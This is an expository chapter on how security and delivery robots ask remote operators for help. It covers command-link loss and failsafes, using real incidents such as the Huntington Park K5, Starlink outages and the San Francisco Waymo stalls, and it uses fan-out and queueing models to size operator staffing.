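A request can also go to an organisation that cannot respond. In June 2019, the police in Huntington Park, a city near Los Angeles, introduced a Knightscope K5 marked "POLICE" in large letters. They wanted it to deter criminals and provide surveillance around the clock. MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates*, which draws on city records, puts the cost at $8,000 a month.

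A few months later, a fight broke out in the car park of Salt Lake Park, where the robot was patrolling. Public accounts of its response come mainly from an NBC News report, which other outlets retold. A witness, Cogo Guebara, ran to the robot and pressed its emergency button several times. According to Gizmodo's *Useless police robot fails to call for help when needed*, the robot told her to get out of the way, continued along its programmed route and occasionally asked people to keep the park clean. Fifteen minutes later, a woman from the fight left on a stretcher with a bleeding cut on her head.

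IFLScience's *Californian RoboCop had to deal with its first crime* quotes Guebara telling NBC that the button "just kept ringing and ringing". Another witness, Rudy Espericuta, called the police on his phone. The police chief explained that calls from the button went to Knightscope. Futurism's *The robot told the woman calling for help* reports that they would continue to go there until the police had developed protocols for handling them.

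Later versions of the story differ. In Business Insider's version, Guebara calls 911 herself. Metro presented "step out of the way" as a dismissal in its headline, *Police robot told woman to go away* (2019), although the robot was probably playing a standard message for people in its path. The title of *Incident 77* in the AI Incident Database describes the robot as ignoring a bystander, but one of the database's classifications lists the nature of the problem as unknown.

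The ringing suggests that the button placed a call, but it is unclear whether anyone at Knightscope answered. Anyone who answered would still have had to phone the police, which Espericuta could do faster. A better detector would have made no difference, because a person had already noticed the fight and asked for help. The mistake was to put a police label and an emergency button on a robot before the police were ready to take its calls. One park visitor asked NBC's reporter, "Should I still call 911?" A notice beside the button could have told visitors to call 911.

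Knightscope has since stated that the button connects people to the police department's dispatchers. The city seems satisfied with the robot, since it renewed the contract for a sixth year in 2024, according to a Knightscope press release. Both statements come from the company, and neither includes how long callers wait for an answer.

### When the police need to reach the operator

Sometimes the responder needs to find the operator. On 15 June 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, had cordoned off an area during a suspected weapons incident when Dot, a DoorDash delivery robot, arrived. The SWAT team, a unit for high-risk operations, used flash-bang explosives on the window of a home, according to KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026). Officers ordered the robot to turn around, but the orders had no effect, according to Prada's *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into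 an Active SWAT Scene* (2026).

Geo News' *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026) reports that a DoorDash robot drove through the scene and later left in a box truck. No operator was present, so the police had to contact DoorDash, which sent a technician to remove the robot. DoorDash said that it had behaved as intended and "stopped and waited safely while authorities managed the scene". The robot may have driven through and stopped at different times. A robot that doesn't understand a situation should usually stop, but this one stopped where the police did not want it, and nobody there could move it by giving it an order.

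La Nación's *¡Salí de ahí! Un robot que hace delivery* mentions two other delivery robots that rolled into a police incident earlier in 2026, and one that entered the marked-off scene of a suspected shooting in Los Angeles in 2022.

The same could happen with a privately owned security robot in a shopping centre car park. Its owner could print an emergency number on it and make sure that someone who can steer the robot always answers. That person would also need a way to check that the caller is a police officer. Otherwise, a thief could phone the control room and have the robot sent away from the fence. Calling back through the police dispatcher would solve this, but would add perhaps a minute.

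### Commercial control rooms

At Anniston, the guard at the console worked for the depot. Commercial customers often get their operator from the robot's maker or another contractor. Knightscope, for example, provides remote analysts, and Cobalt Robotics provides operators. Using an outside operator lets a small office have someone on duty all night without paying for a control room, and an operator who watches many sites gets more practice than one watching a single quiet building.

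A remote operator, however, may never have visited the site and may have no authority over the people who work there. Cobalt's operator had to go through the building manager about the propped-open door, and building security took 45 minutes to arrive. The delay hardly mattered for a forgotten door, but it would have been serious if a burglar had been inside. A faster robot would have shortened it very little.

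One way to shorten the chain is to connect the robot directly to dispatchers, as Dublin, Ohio, did when it gave its K5 a button for reaching them. However, dispatchers then also get accidental presses and pranks. Another way is for one company to employ both the operator and the guard, which Knightscope can now do because it bought a security firm. The operator would still have to call the police like anyone else.

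All these descriptions come from the companies or their customers. Independent measurements of how long commercial control rooms take to answer a robot are hard to find, so buyers cannot compare services. A buyer could at least test one service by pressing the call button at 3 a.m. and timing the answer.

### What a request must contain

Suppose the depot's robot sees someone start to cut the fence. A useful request would contain six things:

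| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | North fence, 40 metres east of the lorry gate, marked on a map that also shows the gatehouse |
| Evidence | Video from ten seconds before the alarm onwards, plus the live picture |
| Urgency | Probable break-in under way, nobody in immediate danger |
| Decision wanted | Send the guard, challenge the person or keep watching? |
| Deadline | Answer within 90 seconds |
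| Confirmation of receipt | Name of the operator who has taken the request, and the time |

The evidence should start before the alarm, because the person may have moved behind a lorry by the time the operator looks. It should also include anything that counts against an intrusion, such as a repair scheduled for that night, because an operator who sees only the suspicious part will probably accept the robot's assessment too often.

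A request has to express its urgency in terms the recipient can use. The supervisor computer at Anniston only had to compare one robot's problem with another's, but a police dispatcher has to compare the cut fence with a car crash across town. "Nobody in immediate danger" helps the dispatcher do that in a way that "Priority 1" doesn't.

If a request contains only "person detected", the operator has to work out what the robot needs. Listing the possible decisions is quicker and lets the operator answer in the terms the robot uses, which mattered for some of the models that Pathak and Krishna tested.

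The deadline depends on the responder as well as the intruder:

time left for the operator = time until the loss − time to pass on the request − responder's travel time.

The thief might need six minutes to cut the fence and drive off with the goods. If calling the guard takes 30 seconds and the guard's drive takes four minutes, the operator has 90 seconds to decide. If the drive takes seven minutes, the guard will arrive too late even if the operator answers at once. The robot should then ask for something the operator can do alone, such as speaking to the thief through the loudspeaker, while the guard or the police set off anyway. The published MDARS rules rank events but give them no deadlines, so a low-ranked request could wait indefinitely if higher-ranked ones kept arriving.

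Confirmation of receipt can mean that a computer has received the message, that a person has opened it, or that a person has agreed to deal with it. Another poll shows an MDARS robot that the link server is working, but not that a guard has looked at the alarm. Guebara heard ringing, which confirmed even less. The robot at the fence needs confirmation that someone has agreed to help, because until then it has reason to keep asking or to try someone else. Once the guard has accepted the job, the robot can stay where it is, keep the thief in view and report which way he runs.

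## Keeping the command link and detecting its loss

A robot's request for help is useless if the command link fails before the robot can send it. Video takes up nearly all of the link's traffic, while commands and status messages about things like position, battery level and alarms are tiny. Sidharth Kaushal, a researcher quoted in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025), explains that the antennas on sea drones help operators guide the craft and view the video they use to classify targets. An operator who loses only the video can still send the robot forward, but cannot see what it is driving towards.

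### Why video fails before short commands

Compressed video typically needs a few million bits per second, while a 200-byte status message sent once a second needs 1,600. When the signal weakens, most modern radios switch to a slower but more reliable mode. Its data rate may be far too low for video but still a hundred times what the status messages need.

Lost data also does more damage to video than to commands. Networks send data in packets, and a single video frame may fill 20 of them. If the network loses 5% of packets at random, a one-packet command arrives 95% of the time, but a complete frame arrives only 36% of the time (0.95^20). The control room can resend a lost command, and at least one of three attempts gets through 99.99% of the time. Resending a lost frame helps much less, because by then the operator needs a newer one. Compression makes the damage worse because it stores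 most frames as changes to earlier ones, so one damaged frame can spoil the next second of video.

A robot's link can therefore pass every test while its operator looks at a frozen picture. A frozen picture of an empty fence looks the same as a live one, so the operator's screen should show how old the latest frame is. If the link is too weak for video, the robot can send a still photograph every few seconds, which is enough for the operator to decide whether to send a guard but not to drive the robot.

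### Which networks carry the link

Wi-Fi on the site has plenty of capacity, and the customer controls it. But steel shelves and parked lorries create dead spots, and a robot may briefly lose its connection as it moves between access points. A mobile network covers a whole town without any equipment on the site, but the customer shares it with everyone else, and it gets congested when something alarming happens and many people use their phones at once.

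In a radio mesh, each robot passes on messages for the others, which helps a signal get around corners but adds delay. Ukrainian drone pilots who use mesh networks often get video with a significant lag, and the equipment is expensive, according to *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Mint. If the video is two seconds late, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second is three metres past where the video shows it.

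Satellite links work far from any mast and well beyond the range of an ordinary radio link, but the antenna needs a view of the sky, so they don't work in warehouses or underground garages. Optical fibre has very high capacity and doesn't depend on a radio signal, but the robot has to drag a cable.

Ground robots generally have more trouble than drones keeping a command link, because hills and buildings block their signals, as The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* points out. A robot behind a container lacks the line of sight to its antenna that a drone at 60 metres usually has.

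Using two networks helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose Wi-Fi and the mobile network are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures were unrelated, both would be down together for only 53 minutes a year. But a power cut can disable both, as can a digger that cuts a cable they share.

### Heartbeats and timeouts

A robot cannot detect a failed link directly, so it infers the failure when expected messages stop arriving. The robot and the control room therefore send each other short messages, called heartbeats, at regular intervals. Each side restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives and declares the link lost if the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout. Like the polling of the MDARS warehouse robots, heartbeats test the link but not whether an operator is watching.

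Links can also fail in only one direction. If the robot's transmitter breaks, the robot still receives the control room's heartbeats and continues its patrol, but nobody receives its alarms. The robot can detect this fault if each side's heartbeats include the number of the last heartbeat it received from the other.

With one heartbeat a second and a timeout of five misses, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 7.5 metres before it declares the link lost. This matters a great deal in teleoperation, because the robot may still be carrying out the last order, but hardly matters if the robot steers itself and avoids obstacles. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for a widely used open-source drone autopilot, tells users to keep the timeout for manual control short because the drone continues to fly by the last known position of the control stick. One of Dublin's police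 drones, at its top speed of 45 miles an hour, would cover 100 metres in five seconds.

A shorter timeout produces more false alarms. If the network carries one heartbeat per second, or 86,400 a day, and loses 5% of them independently, it will lose k in a row roughly 86,400 × 0.05^k times a day.

| Misses before the robot declares a loss | Distance travelled at 1.5 m/s | False declarations |
|---|---|---|
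| 1 | 1.5 m | 4,320 a day |
| 2 | 3 m | 216 a day |
| 3 | 4.5 m | 10 or 11 a day |
| 5 | 7.5 m | 1 in 37 days |
| 10 | 15 m | 1 in more than 300,000 years |

A limit of five missed heartbeats is a worse compromise than it looks, because real losses come in bursts. Whatever blocked one heartbeat is usually still there a second later. A robot that drives behind a lorry for ten seconds will miss five in a row, which would be expected only once in 300,000 years if losses were independent.

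Suppose the network still loses 5% of heartbeats overall, but after one miss, the next heartbeat is also lost 80% of the time. The 4,320 daily misses then form about 864 bursts with an average length of five seconds. About 41% of them last for at least five heartbeats, so the robot declares a loss roughly 350 times a day, or once every four minutes. That is about 13,000 times the earlier estimate, even though the average loss rate is the same as in the table.

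Bursts in the field can last longer than this. In October 2026, a Ukrainian corps reported that its satellite connections were cutting out for 10 to 20 seconds at a time, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). A patrol robot with a timeout long enough to ignore a 20-second gap would travel 30 metres before reacting to a real loss.

A better solution is to use two timers. After most failures, a drone running PX4 by default holds its position for a set time before returning or landing, giving the user a chance to notice and intervene. The manual suggests a longer delay for long-range flights, so that a brief dropout doesn't end the mission. The depot's robot could likewise stop after two seconds without a signal and wait a minute before doing anything else. It would stop often, but a short pause beside a fence does little harm.

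The right numbers depend on the site. The depot could let the robot drive its routes for a few weeks and record where each gap in the link occurs and how long it lasts. If nearly all the gaps last either less than eight seconds or more than five minutes, a ten-second timeout will separate the short ones from the long ones well. *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a manual from the drone maker DeltaQuad, gives a default of 60 seconds before the aircraft heads home. That may suit a drone following a planned route, but a drone flying at the speed of Dublin's would travel 1.2 kilometres in that time.

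When the link comes back, the robot also has to discard old commands. An operator who pressed "forward" six times without effect does not want the robot to carry out all six. A time stamp on each command lets the robot ignore any that are more than, say, a second old.

### What the robot does after losing the link

Someone has to choose the robot's lost-link behaviour in advance, because nobody can change it remotely after the link fails. Every option is sensible in some places and dangerous in others.

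The simplest response to a lost link is to stop. Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, normally sits down and powers off, according to the company's *AutoReturn Service*. This is safe in a wide warehouse aisle at night but dangerous where other vehicles expect the way to be clear. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled and another hit its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, Reuters reported. The cause was a software glitch, but a boat that stopped because of a lost link would have been just as much in the way. A robot that stops in a dead spot also never regains the signal, so somebody has to go and fetch it.

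A robot can also continue its task when it loses the link. PX4 lets users turn off the lost-link response in particular flight modes so that a drone can finish a planned route. For a patrol robot inside a locked yard, continuing is probably the best response if the link is lost only briefly. The robot can store its video and send it later. But it can't alert anyone if it finds an intruder, and nobody can order it to stay out if the police close off part of the yard.

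Returning to the last point with a signal works well when the robot lost the link by driving into a dead spot, such as the lower level of a garage. Spot has an optional function that walks it back along its recent path. Boston Dynamics warns that the robot will then be walking unsupervised, which can be dangerous for anyone nearby. If it gets trapped, it may keep trying to return until its battery runs low. The user can limit how far it goes, but the limit applies to the straight-line distance from where it lost the signal, so it may walk much farther on a winding path.

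The function also works only for the user who switched it on. If a guard enables it and a colleague takes over the controls at the change of shift, the colleague must enable it again, or Spot will sit down and power off if it loses the link. If the whole network is down, Spot walks to the end of its return path, still receives nothing, and sits down there.

Returning to base is a common choice for drones. For ground vehicles, ArduPilot's *Failsafes*, the manual for another open-source autopilot, describes a choice between going home, holding position and SmartRTL, which retraces the outward route. Going home is safe if the route is clear and the battery will last. It is a poor response to an intruder, who could send the robot away by breaking its link.

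To return home after losing the link, a robot must know where it is. Jamming that blocks the command link may block satellite navigation too. If a PX4 drone on an automatic flight loses its position, it tries to return, lands if it cannot, and descends if it has no position estimate. PX4 can also compare the remaining battery time with the time needed to get home. But for many batteries, the user has to enter the battery's capacity for this check to work. Without a battery-time estimate, the check never triggers and the user gets no warning.

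A drone that loses its link can also hover or circle to give the link time to recover. This suits a short outage early in the flight, but a drone with a low battery should not wait long. Another option is to land on the spot, which is safe over an empty field but dangerous over a busy road. Users can cause such a landing without intending to, because when two failures occur together, PX4 takes the more severe of the two responses, and it ranks landing as more severe than returning. For example, a police force might choose "return" for a lost hand controller and "land" for a lost ground station. If both failed together, the drone would land where it was, even over a busy road.

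The depot could store a different lost-link behaviour for each stretch of the route instead of choosing one for the whole site. On losing the link, the robot would continue along the fence, go back up the ramp if it was underground, and clear the lorry gate before stopping. Boston Dynamics has moved in this direction by combining Spot's lost-link responses in a single service, which its *Release Notes* call the Keepalive Service.

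### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is an armed, tracked Russian vehicle that soldiers control remotely. Russia tested it in Syria, and Andrei Anisimov, a defence ministry researcher, made the results public at a conference in St Petersburg on 3–6 April 2018.

Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* reports that the average effective control range among low-rise buildings was 300 to 500 metres, compared with an official range of 1.8 miles (about 2,900 metres). Operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The American Foreign Policy Council gives the same figures, also from Anisimov's report.

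These numbers are a good example of losses that come in bursts. If every loss had lasted as long as the report allows, the two long ones would account for 180 of the 197 minutes without control. A timeout of a minute or so would have ignored most of the short losses, but no timeout helps with a loss of an hour and a half. During a loss that long, the vehicle needs a lost-link behaviour that makes sense in battle, or a crew close enough to recover it. At 300 metres, the crew would be close enough, but also within range of enemy fire.

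Task & Purpose points out that the report does not make clear what "loss of control" means. The term could cover anything from a frozen picture to a vehicle that did not respond to commands. The report also omits the number of hours the vehicles operated, so 19 losses could be many or few. The short range is more telling, because it shows that the link failed under fairly ordinary conditions. The report attributes it to low-rise buildings, and most security robots work near those.

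### The Starlink outages of 2025

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is hard to jam, and Ukraine's armed forces use thousands of its terminals. On 24 July 2025, it failed worldwide. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote at 10:41 p.m. that Starlink was down "across the entire front" (Reuters, *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*, 2025). Service returned by about 1:05 a.m. A Starlink vice president attributed the outage to the failure of "key internal software services that operate the core network" (Protz, *Starlink back online overnight*, 2025).

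Brovdi said that units had flown combat missions without a video feed and had used strike drones for reconnaissance. The units could still work, but with worse information. He called for more varied means of communication. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose system collects video from thousands of Ukrainian drone crews, told Reuters that the outage showed the risk of depending on cloud services to command units. A crew may have a working radio link to its drone and still be unable to share the drone's video with anyone else. The effect on Ukrainian operations is hard to measure because Brovdi didn't say how many missions failed or how many drones were lost.

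Another global Starlink outage, in August 2025, halted a US Navy test off California. Two dozen drone boats that were supposed to be autonomous drifted for almost an hour when their operators could not reach them. This account comes from Jeans's Reuters article, *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026), which draws on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. Neither the Navy nor SpaceX commented.

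Starlink had also struggled in a Navy test that April, when there was no global outage. Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing* quotes a report that attributed the trouble to "limitations under multiple-vehicle load". A link that works well with one robot may be too slow for ten, so a buyer who plans to run ten should test ten at once, with all their cameras on.

SpaceX advertises average uptime of more than 99.9%, which still allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year. The July and August outages together lasted about three and a half hours, so a customer could have experienced both and still have had 99.9% uptime for the year. For a guard robot, it matters a lot whether the downtime is spread over the year a few seconds at a time or takes up one whole evening.

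### When the owner of the network changes the rules

In October 2026, Ukrainian units using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, lost their links while the satellites were working normally. From the night of 13–14 October, their terminals disconnected when they moved too fast. The cutoff speed varied between units from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), and then settled at about 160.

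Nobody had warned the Ukrainian drone crews that they could lose their Starlink signal. One soldier quoted in *Starlink* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, said his unit first blamed the weather. His unit warned others not to launch, but some units lost drones, worth millions of dollars in total. NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) reported that others cancelled missions near Huliaipole in the south.

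Full speed returned on 24 October. Ukraine's defence ministry said the terminals were by then working at over 400 kilometres an hour, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). Drone units encountered the 160-kilometre-an-hour limit again from 10 November, and by late November it reportedly applied only over Russian-occupied territory.

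Who gave the order is still disputed. Three officials told Reuters that it came from inside the White House (Military Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026), but a senior US official denied that the president had made any such request. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says that the US government sets the limits, but the *Wall Street Journal* reports that Musk ordered them.

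A speed limit of 160 kilometres an hour would not affect a patrol robot at walking pace, and it barely affected Ukrainian ground units with stationary terminals. But a security firm that rents its link from a mobile operator also depends on someone else's decisions, such as which customers get priority when the network is busy.

A missed heartbeat shows that the link has failed, but not why, and the best lost-link behaviour depends on the cause. A robot in a dead spot should go back to where it last had a signal, but that won't help during a worldwide outage. If a burglar has deliberately blocked the signal, the robot should probably stay and record. A robot can sometimes guess the cause. If it has lost the signal at the same pillar every night for a month, the pillar is probably blocking it. If it loses a strong signal in the open for the first time, a guard should check on it, and the control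 room can send one as soon as the robot's heartbeats stop arriving.

### Jamming, fibre and autonomy in Ukraine

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a command link uses, so the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. In Ukraine, both sides jam each other's drones constantly. Crews can switch to other frequencies, but the other side then jams those too.

Some drones are controlled through optical fibre instead of radio, so radio jammers have no effect on the link. The drone unrolls a very thin fibre behind it as it flies, and video and commands travel through the fibre as light. Carrying the spool limits the drone's range and payload, and the drone loses its link if the fibre snags and breaks. According to Mint, most of Ukraine's short-range drones are still radio-controlled, and only some use fibre.

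Ukrainian units turned to satellites for drones that fly further, so a limit on Starshield hurt them badly. Mobile networks are an alternative, but they cover only some areas and the Russians can jam them more easily. Another is HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service, which needs specialists on hand during missions. Many drones would also have to go back to the manufacturer before they could use a different system.

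The other answer was to make the machine depend less on its link. On some newer drones, the operator marks a target while the connection still works, and onboard software steers the last stretch, where jamming is often heaviest. Letting the software choose a target without any link is a much bigger step. A Ukrainian drone battalion told Militarnyi that it had expected Starlink restrictions sooner or later, and that some systems work without it.

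A depot is unlikely to face a military jammer, although small illegal ones exist. It can still use both ideas on a smaller scale. Fibre suits a fixed sentry post but not a patrol robot, because lorries would run over the trailing cable. However, the depot can run fibre to its Wi-Fi access points, as Anniston did between the warehouse and the guard post, so that only the last few dozen metres depend on radio. And if the operator approves a task such as "follow this person as far as the gate" while the link works, the robot can finish it after the link fails.

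### One link as a target

If one link can command every robot on a site, an attacker who gained control of it could halt every patrol at once or watch through every camera.

Authentication makes the robot carry out a command only if a cryptographic check confirms that the command is new and came from the control room. Without the check that a command is new, an attacker could record a genuine one and resend it later. Encryption prevents outsiders from reading the video and the commands. Neither measure stops jamming or an attacker who has an operator's password.

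A separate stop channel lets people halt a robot even if someone else has taken over the main link. Spot has an emergency stop with its own timeout, and the function that walks the robot back to where it last had a signal cannot override it. If the timeout expires during the return, Spot sits down and powers off. Losing the stop channel therefore also halts the robot, so the patrol depends on two links. The stop channel should only be able to stop the robot, so that an attacker who captured it could end the patrol but not drive the robot.

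## What happens when more robots ask than operators can answer

Even when the command link works perfectly, a robot may get no answer because the operator is busy with another robot. Security firms want each operator to watch many robots, since a robot that needs its own operator doesn't save on wages. But the more robots an operator watches, the more often two of them need help at once.

### Fan-out

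Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can supervise without performance dropping. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again.

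fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each of the depot's robots can patrol for ten minutes without help and an interaction takes one minute, the fan-out is 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11. The operator spends a minute on each of the other ten robots and gets back to the first just as it needs help again. A teleoperated robot has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about one.

A high fan-out can be misleading, because a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, which raises its neglect time and fan-out even though it patrols less ground. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that interaction time is mostly thinking time, since the operator has to pick a robot, understand its situation and decide what it should do before entering the command. They suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. For example, an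 operator who switches to a robot's front camera may see a fence but not know about a lorry the robot passed ten seconds earlier.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood restate the formula using the time a robot stays active, a version researchers still use. *FleetScape* (2026) applies it to drones on inspection flights. In pilot tests, people took about 51 seconds to replan a drone's route and about 38 seconds to steer one by hand after a collision warning or GPS loss. The formula suggested a fleet of about ten drones, so the main experiment used fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

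The formula gives an upper limit that no real operator could sustain. With 11 robots, the depot's operator would be busy every second of the shift, and each request would have to arrive exactly when the previous one ended. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. That would limit the depot to seven robots per operator. They also add waiting time to the formula:

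fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot waits an extra minute before the operator gets to it, the fan-out, or number of robots one operator can handle, falls from 11 to 6. A four-minute wait lowers it to 3. Waiting time includes both time in the queue and time in trouble before anyone notices. Even with waiting time included, Cummings and Mitchell regard the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

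An operator's trust in the robots also affects fan-out. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the time a robot can work alone from the time its operator thinks it can. In a validation study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out, and the more the operator misjudges the robot, the further the real fan-out falls below its limit. Suppose an operator at the depot doesn't trust the robots and checks each one every three minutes, although they could work alone for ten. The first formula then gives a fan-out of 4 instead of 11. If the operator trusts the robots too much, they stand idle until the next check.

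### How operators divide their attention

Cummings and Mitchell based their correction on an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions for two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. The simplest of the four versions of the software showed the schedule as a table, and the most automated armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

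On average, drones waited 35 seconds in the queue, 82 seconds while the operator worked on the problem, and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed that they needed anything. Including these waits lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control, by 36% for the software version that fired by itself and by up to 67% for the others.

Another version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak. A patrol robot that asks for help would probably not go unnoticed for as long as these drones did, because it can ring an alarm. Many of the drones simply circled until someone remembered them. But an alarm doesn't help with problems the robot hasn't detected.

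Operators are also poor judges of how many robots they can handle. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, asked 16 people to send simulated robots into a building to fetch 22 objects in eight minutes. Each person did this with two, four, six and eight robots. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end. People collected the most objects with about six robots, and they lost more robots with every increase in team size. With eight robots, they could have left two outside and scored as well as they did with six, but only three of the 16 did. The rest sent in too many and spent the last minute rushing to get robots out without objects.

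*Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) describes a model, based on a review of earlier research, in which each added vehicle brings a smaller gain until the next one brings a loss.

Crandall and colleagues then had a computer calculate which robot the operator should help at each moment. They predicted that following its choices would raise the score by nearly three points. Twelve new participants tried this with eight robots. They chose the robots themselves in one run, saw the computer's suggestions highlighted in another, and were assigned robots by the computer in a third. The scores did not differ significantly. Each interaction took 1.6 seconds longer when the computer assigned the robot than when participants chose it, partly because they had to work out the situation of a robot they hadn't picked. Eight of the 12 liked the suggestions best,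 and eight liked the assignments least, although the assignments made the work feel easier.

The prediction also failed because the researchers had upgraded their computer, and the new mouse wheel was more sensitive. This cut the time for a visual search from 20 seconds to 15, which was enough to make the model's forecasts unreliable. A security firm that calculates its staffing from last year's answer times could likewise end up with too many or too few operators if a software update changed those times.

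Newer studies look at how people share the work. In *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve robots during training. One only teleoperates, while the other watches the robots on the floor, resets them and presses a key when a robot needs the teleoperator. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) tests a method for assigning each failure of a nursing robot to either a remote operator or a colleague in the room. The 20 participants worked in pairs, and each had to pause another task to help the robot. A depot guard who also signs in lorries would face similar interruptions.

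Too little work can also be a problem. Cummings and Mitchell note that operators can lose track of events through boredom as well as overload. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), remote operators helped automated vehicles past road works, handling one or two requests at a time, and were more satisfied with two. These operators were alert and rested, so the result may not hold on a night shift.

Fan-out may be lower for surveillance than in most of these experiments. *Should we get involved?* (Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner, 2025) cites a simulation by Humann and Pollard in which one operator could effectively control up to three surveillance drones. A fan-out measured for one type of robot cannot safely be applied to another, because their neglect times may differ by a factor of a hundred.

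### Forty robots and three operators

Fan-out is based on averages, but requests arrive in clusters, even when nothing unusual is happening. Queueing theory can estimate the resulting waits. In an invented example, a control room with three operators supervises 40 robots on several sites. Each robot sends three requests an hour, and an answer takes one minute on average. The workload looks manageable, because 120 requests arrive each hour, the operators can answer 180, and each operator is busy only two-thirds of the time.

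The Erlang C formula, developed for telephone exchanges, gives the probability that a request has to wait. It depends on the number of operators, c, and the workload, a, which is the number of requests per minute times the minutes per answer. Here c = 3 and a = 2.

B = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a) = (8 ÷ 6) × 3 = 4

S = 1 + a + a² ÷ 2 = 1 + 2 + 2 = 5

probability of waiting = B ÷ (S + B) = 4 ÷ 9 ≈ 44%

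(S has one term for each number of busy operators that leaves someone free: none, one or two.) The mean wait is this probability times the answer time, divided by c − a, or about 27 seconds.

Waits vary widely around that average. More than half the requests get an operator at once, and the others wait a minute on average. About 10% of all requests wait longer than 90 seconds. In the earlier example of a thief cutting the depot's fence, the operator had 90 seconds to decide, so roughly one such request in ten would reach the operator too late.

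If the same three operators each looked after a separate third of the robots, the robots would wait much longer, two minutes on average, because one operator could have four robots waiting while another had none. But sharing all the robots requires each operator to know three times as many robots and sites. *A Smart Multi Telepresence Robot Management System*, by Prabakar, Tope and Kim, describes software that can assign several remotely controlled patrol robots to one police officer, or several officers to one robot, and change the assignments when something fails.

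A fourth operator would cut the mean wait from 27 seconds to about 5. Each operator would then be busy only half the time, and that idle time keeps the waits short.

### When one event affects every robot

Erlang C assumes that robots ask for help independently, but a power cut, thick fog or an evacuation can make all of them ask at once. The three operators can answer 180 requests an hour. 40 robots reach that limit at 4.5 requests an hour each, only 50% more than on an ordinary night.

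Beyond this point, Erlang C no longer works, because it assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, so the queue grows forever. Real robots are limited in number. If a robot stops while it waits and sends no new request, then every robot in the queue reduces the number of new requests. The system settles where the working robots send requests just as fast as the operators answer them:

working robots = answers per hour ÷ requests per hour from each working robot

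At six requests an hour, this gives 180 ÷ 6 = 30 working robots, so about 10 are stopped. The top row of the table below uses Erlang C, and the other rows use this approximation.

| Requests per hour from each working robot | Working | Stopped | Average time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | 3 | 1.5 minutes |
| 6 | 30 | 10 | 3.3 minutes |
| 12 | 15 | 25 | 8.3 minutes |
| 30 | 6 | 34 | 11.3 minutes |

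The approximation assumes that the operators are never idle and ignores random variation. A calculation with random arrivals gives 10.6 stopped robots instead of 10 at six requests an hour, and the same 34 at thirty. The assumption that an answer takes one minute is more doubtful, since tired operators may slow down, or rush and make mistakes. Robots that keep patrolling while they wait may also send more requests, so the queue could keep growing.

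If an event raises the rate from three to thirty requests an hour, more than 30 of the 40 robots will have stopped within five minutes. Once the rate returns to normal, the operators need about 17 minutes to bring the number of stopped robots back down to three, even if every waiting request still takes only a minute. They could save some time by discarding questions that were resolved when the event ended.

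### The San Francisco blackout

The best-documented real case of robots requesting more help than operators could give involved Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in several American cities, rather than security robots. When a car's software is uncertain, it can send a question to an operator, whom Waymo calls a fleet response or remote assistance agent. The operator gives advice but does not drive the car. According to Waymo (2024), the car continues to use its own information while it waits and may resolve the problem if the scene changes.

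On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes the consequences in its account of a public hearing on 2 March 2026. Over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and emergency crews removed at least two themselves. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

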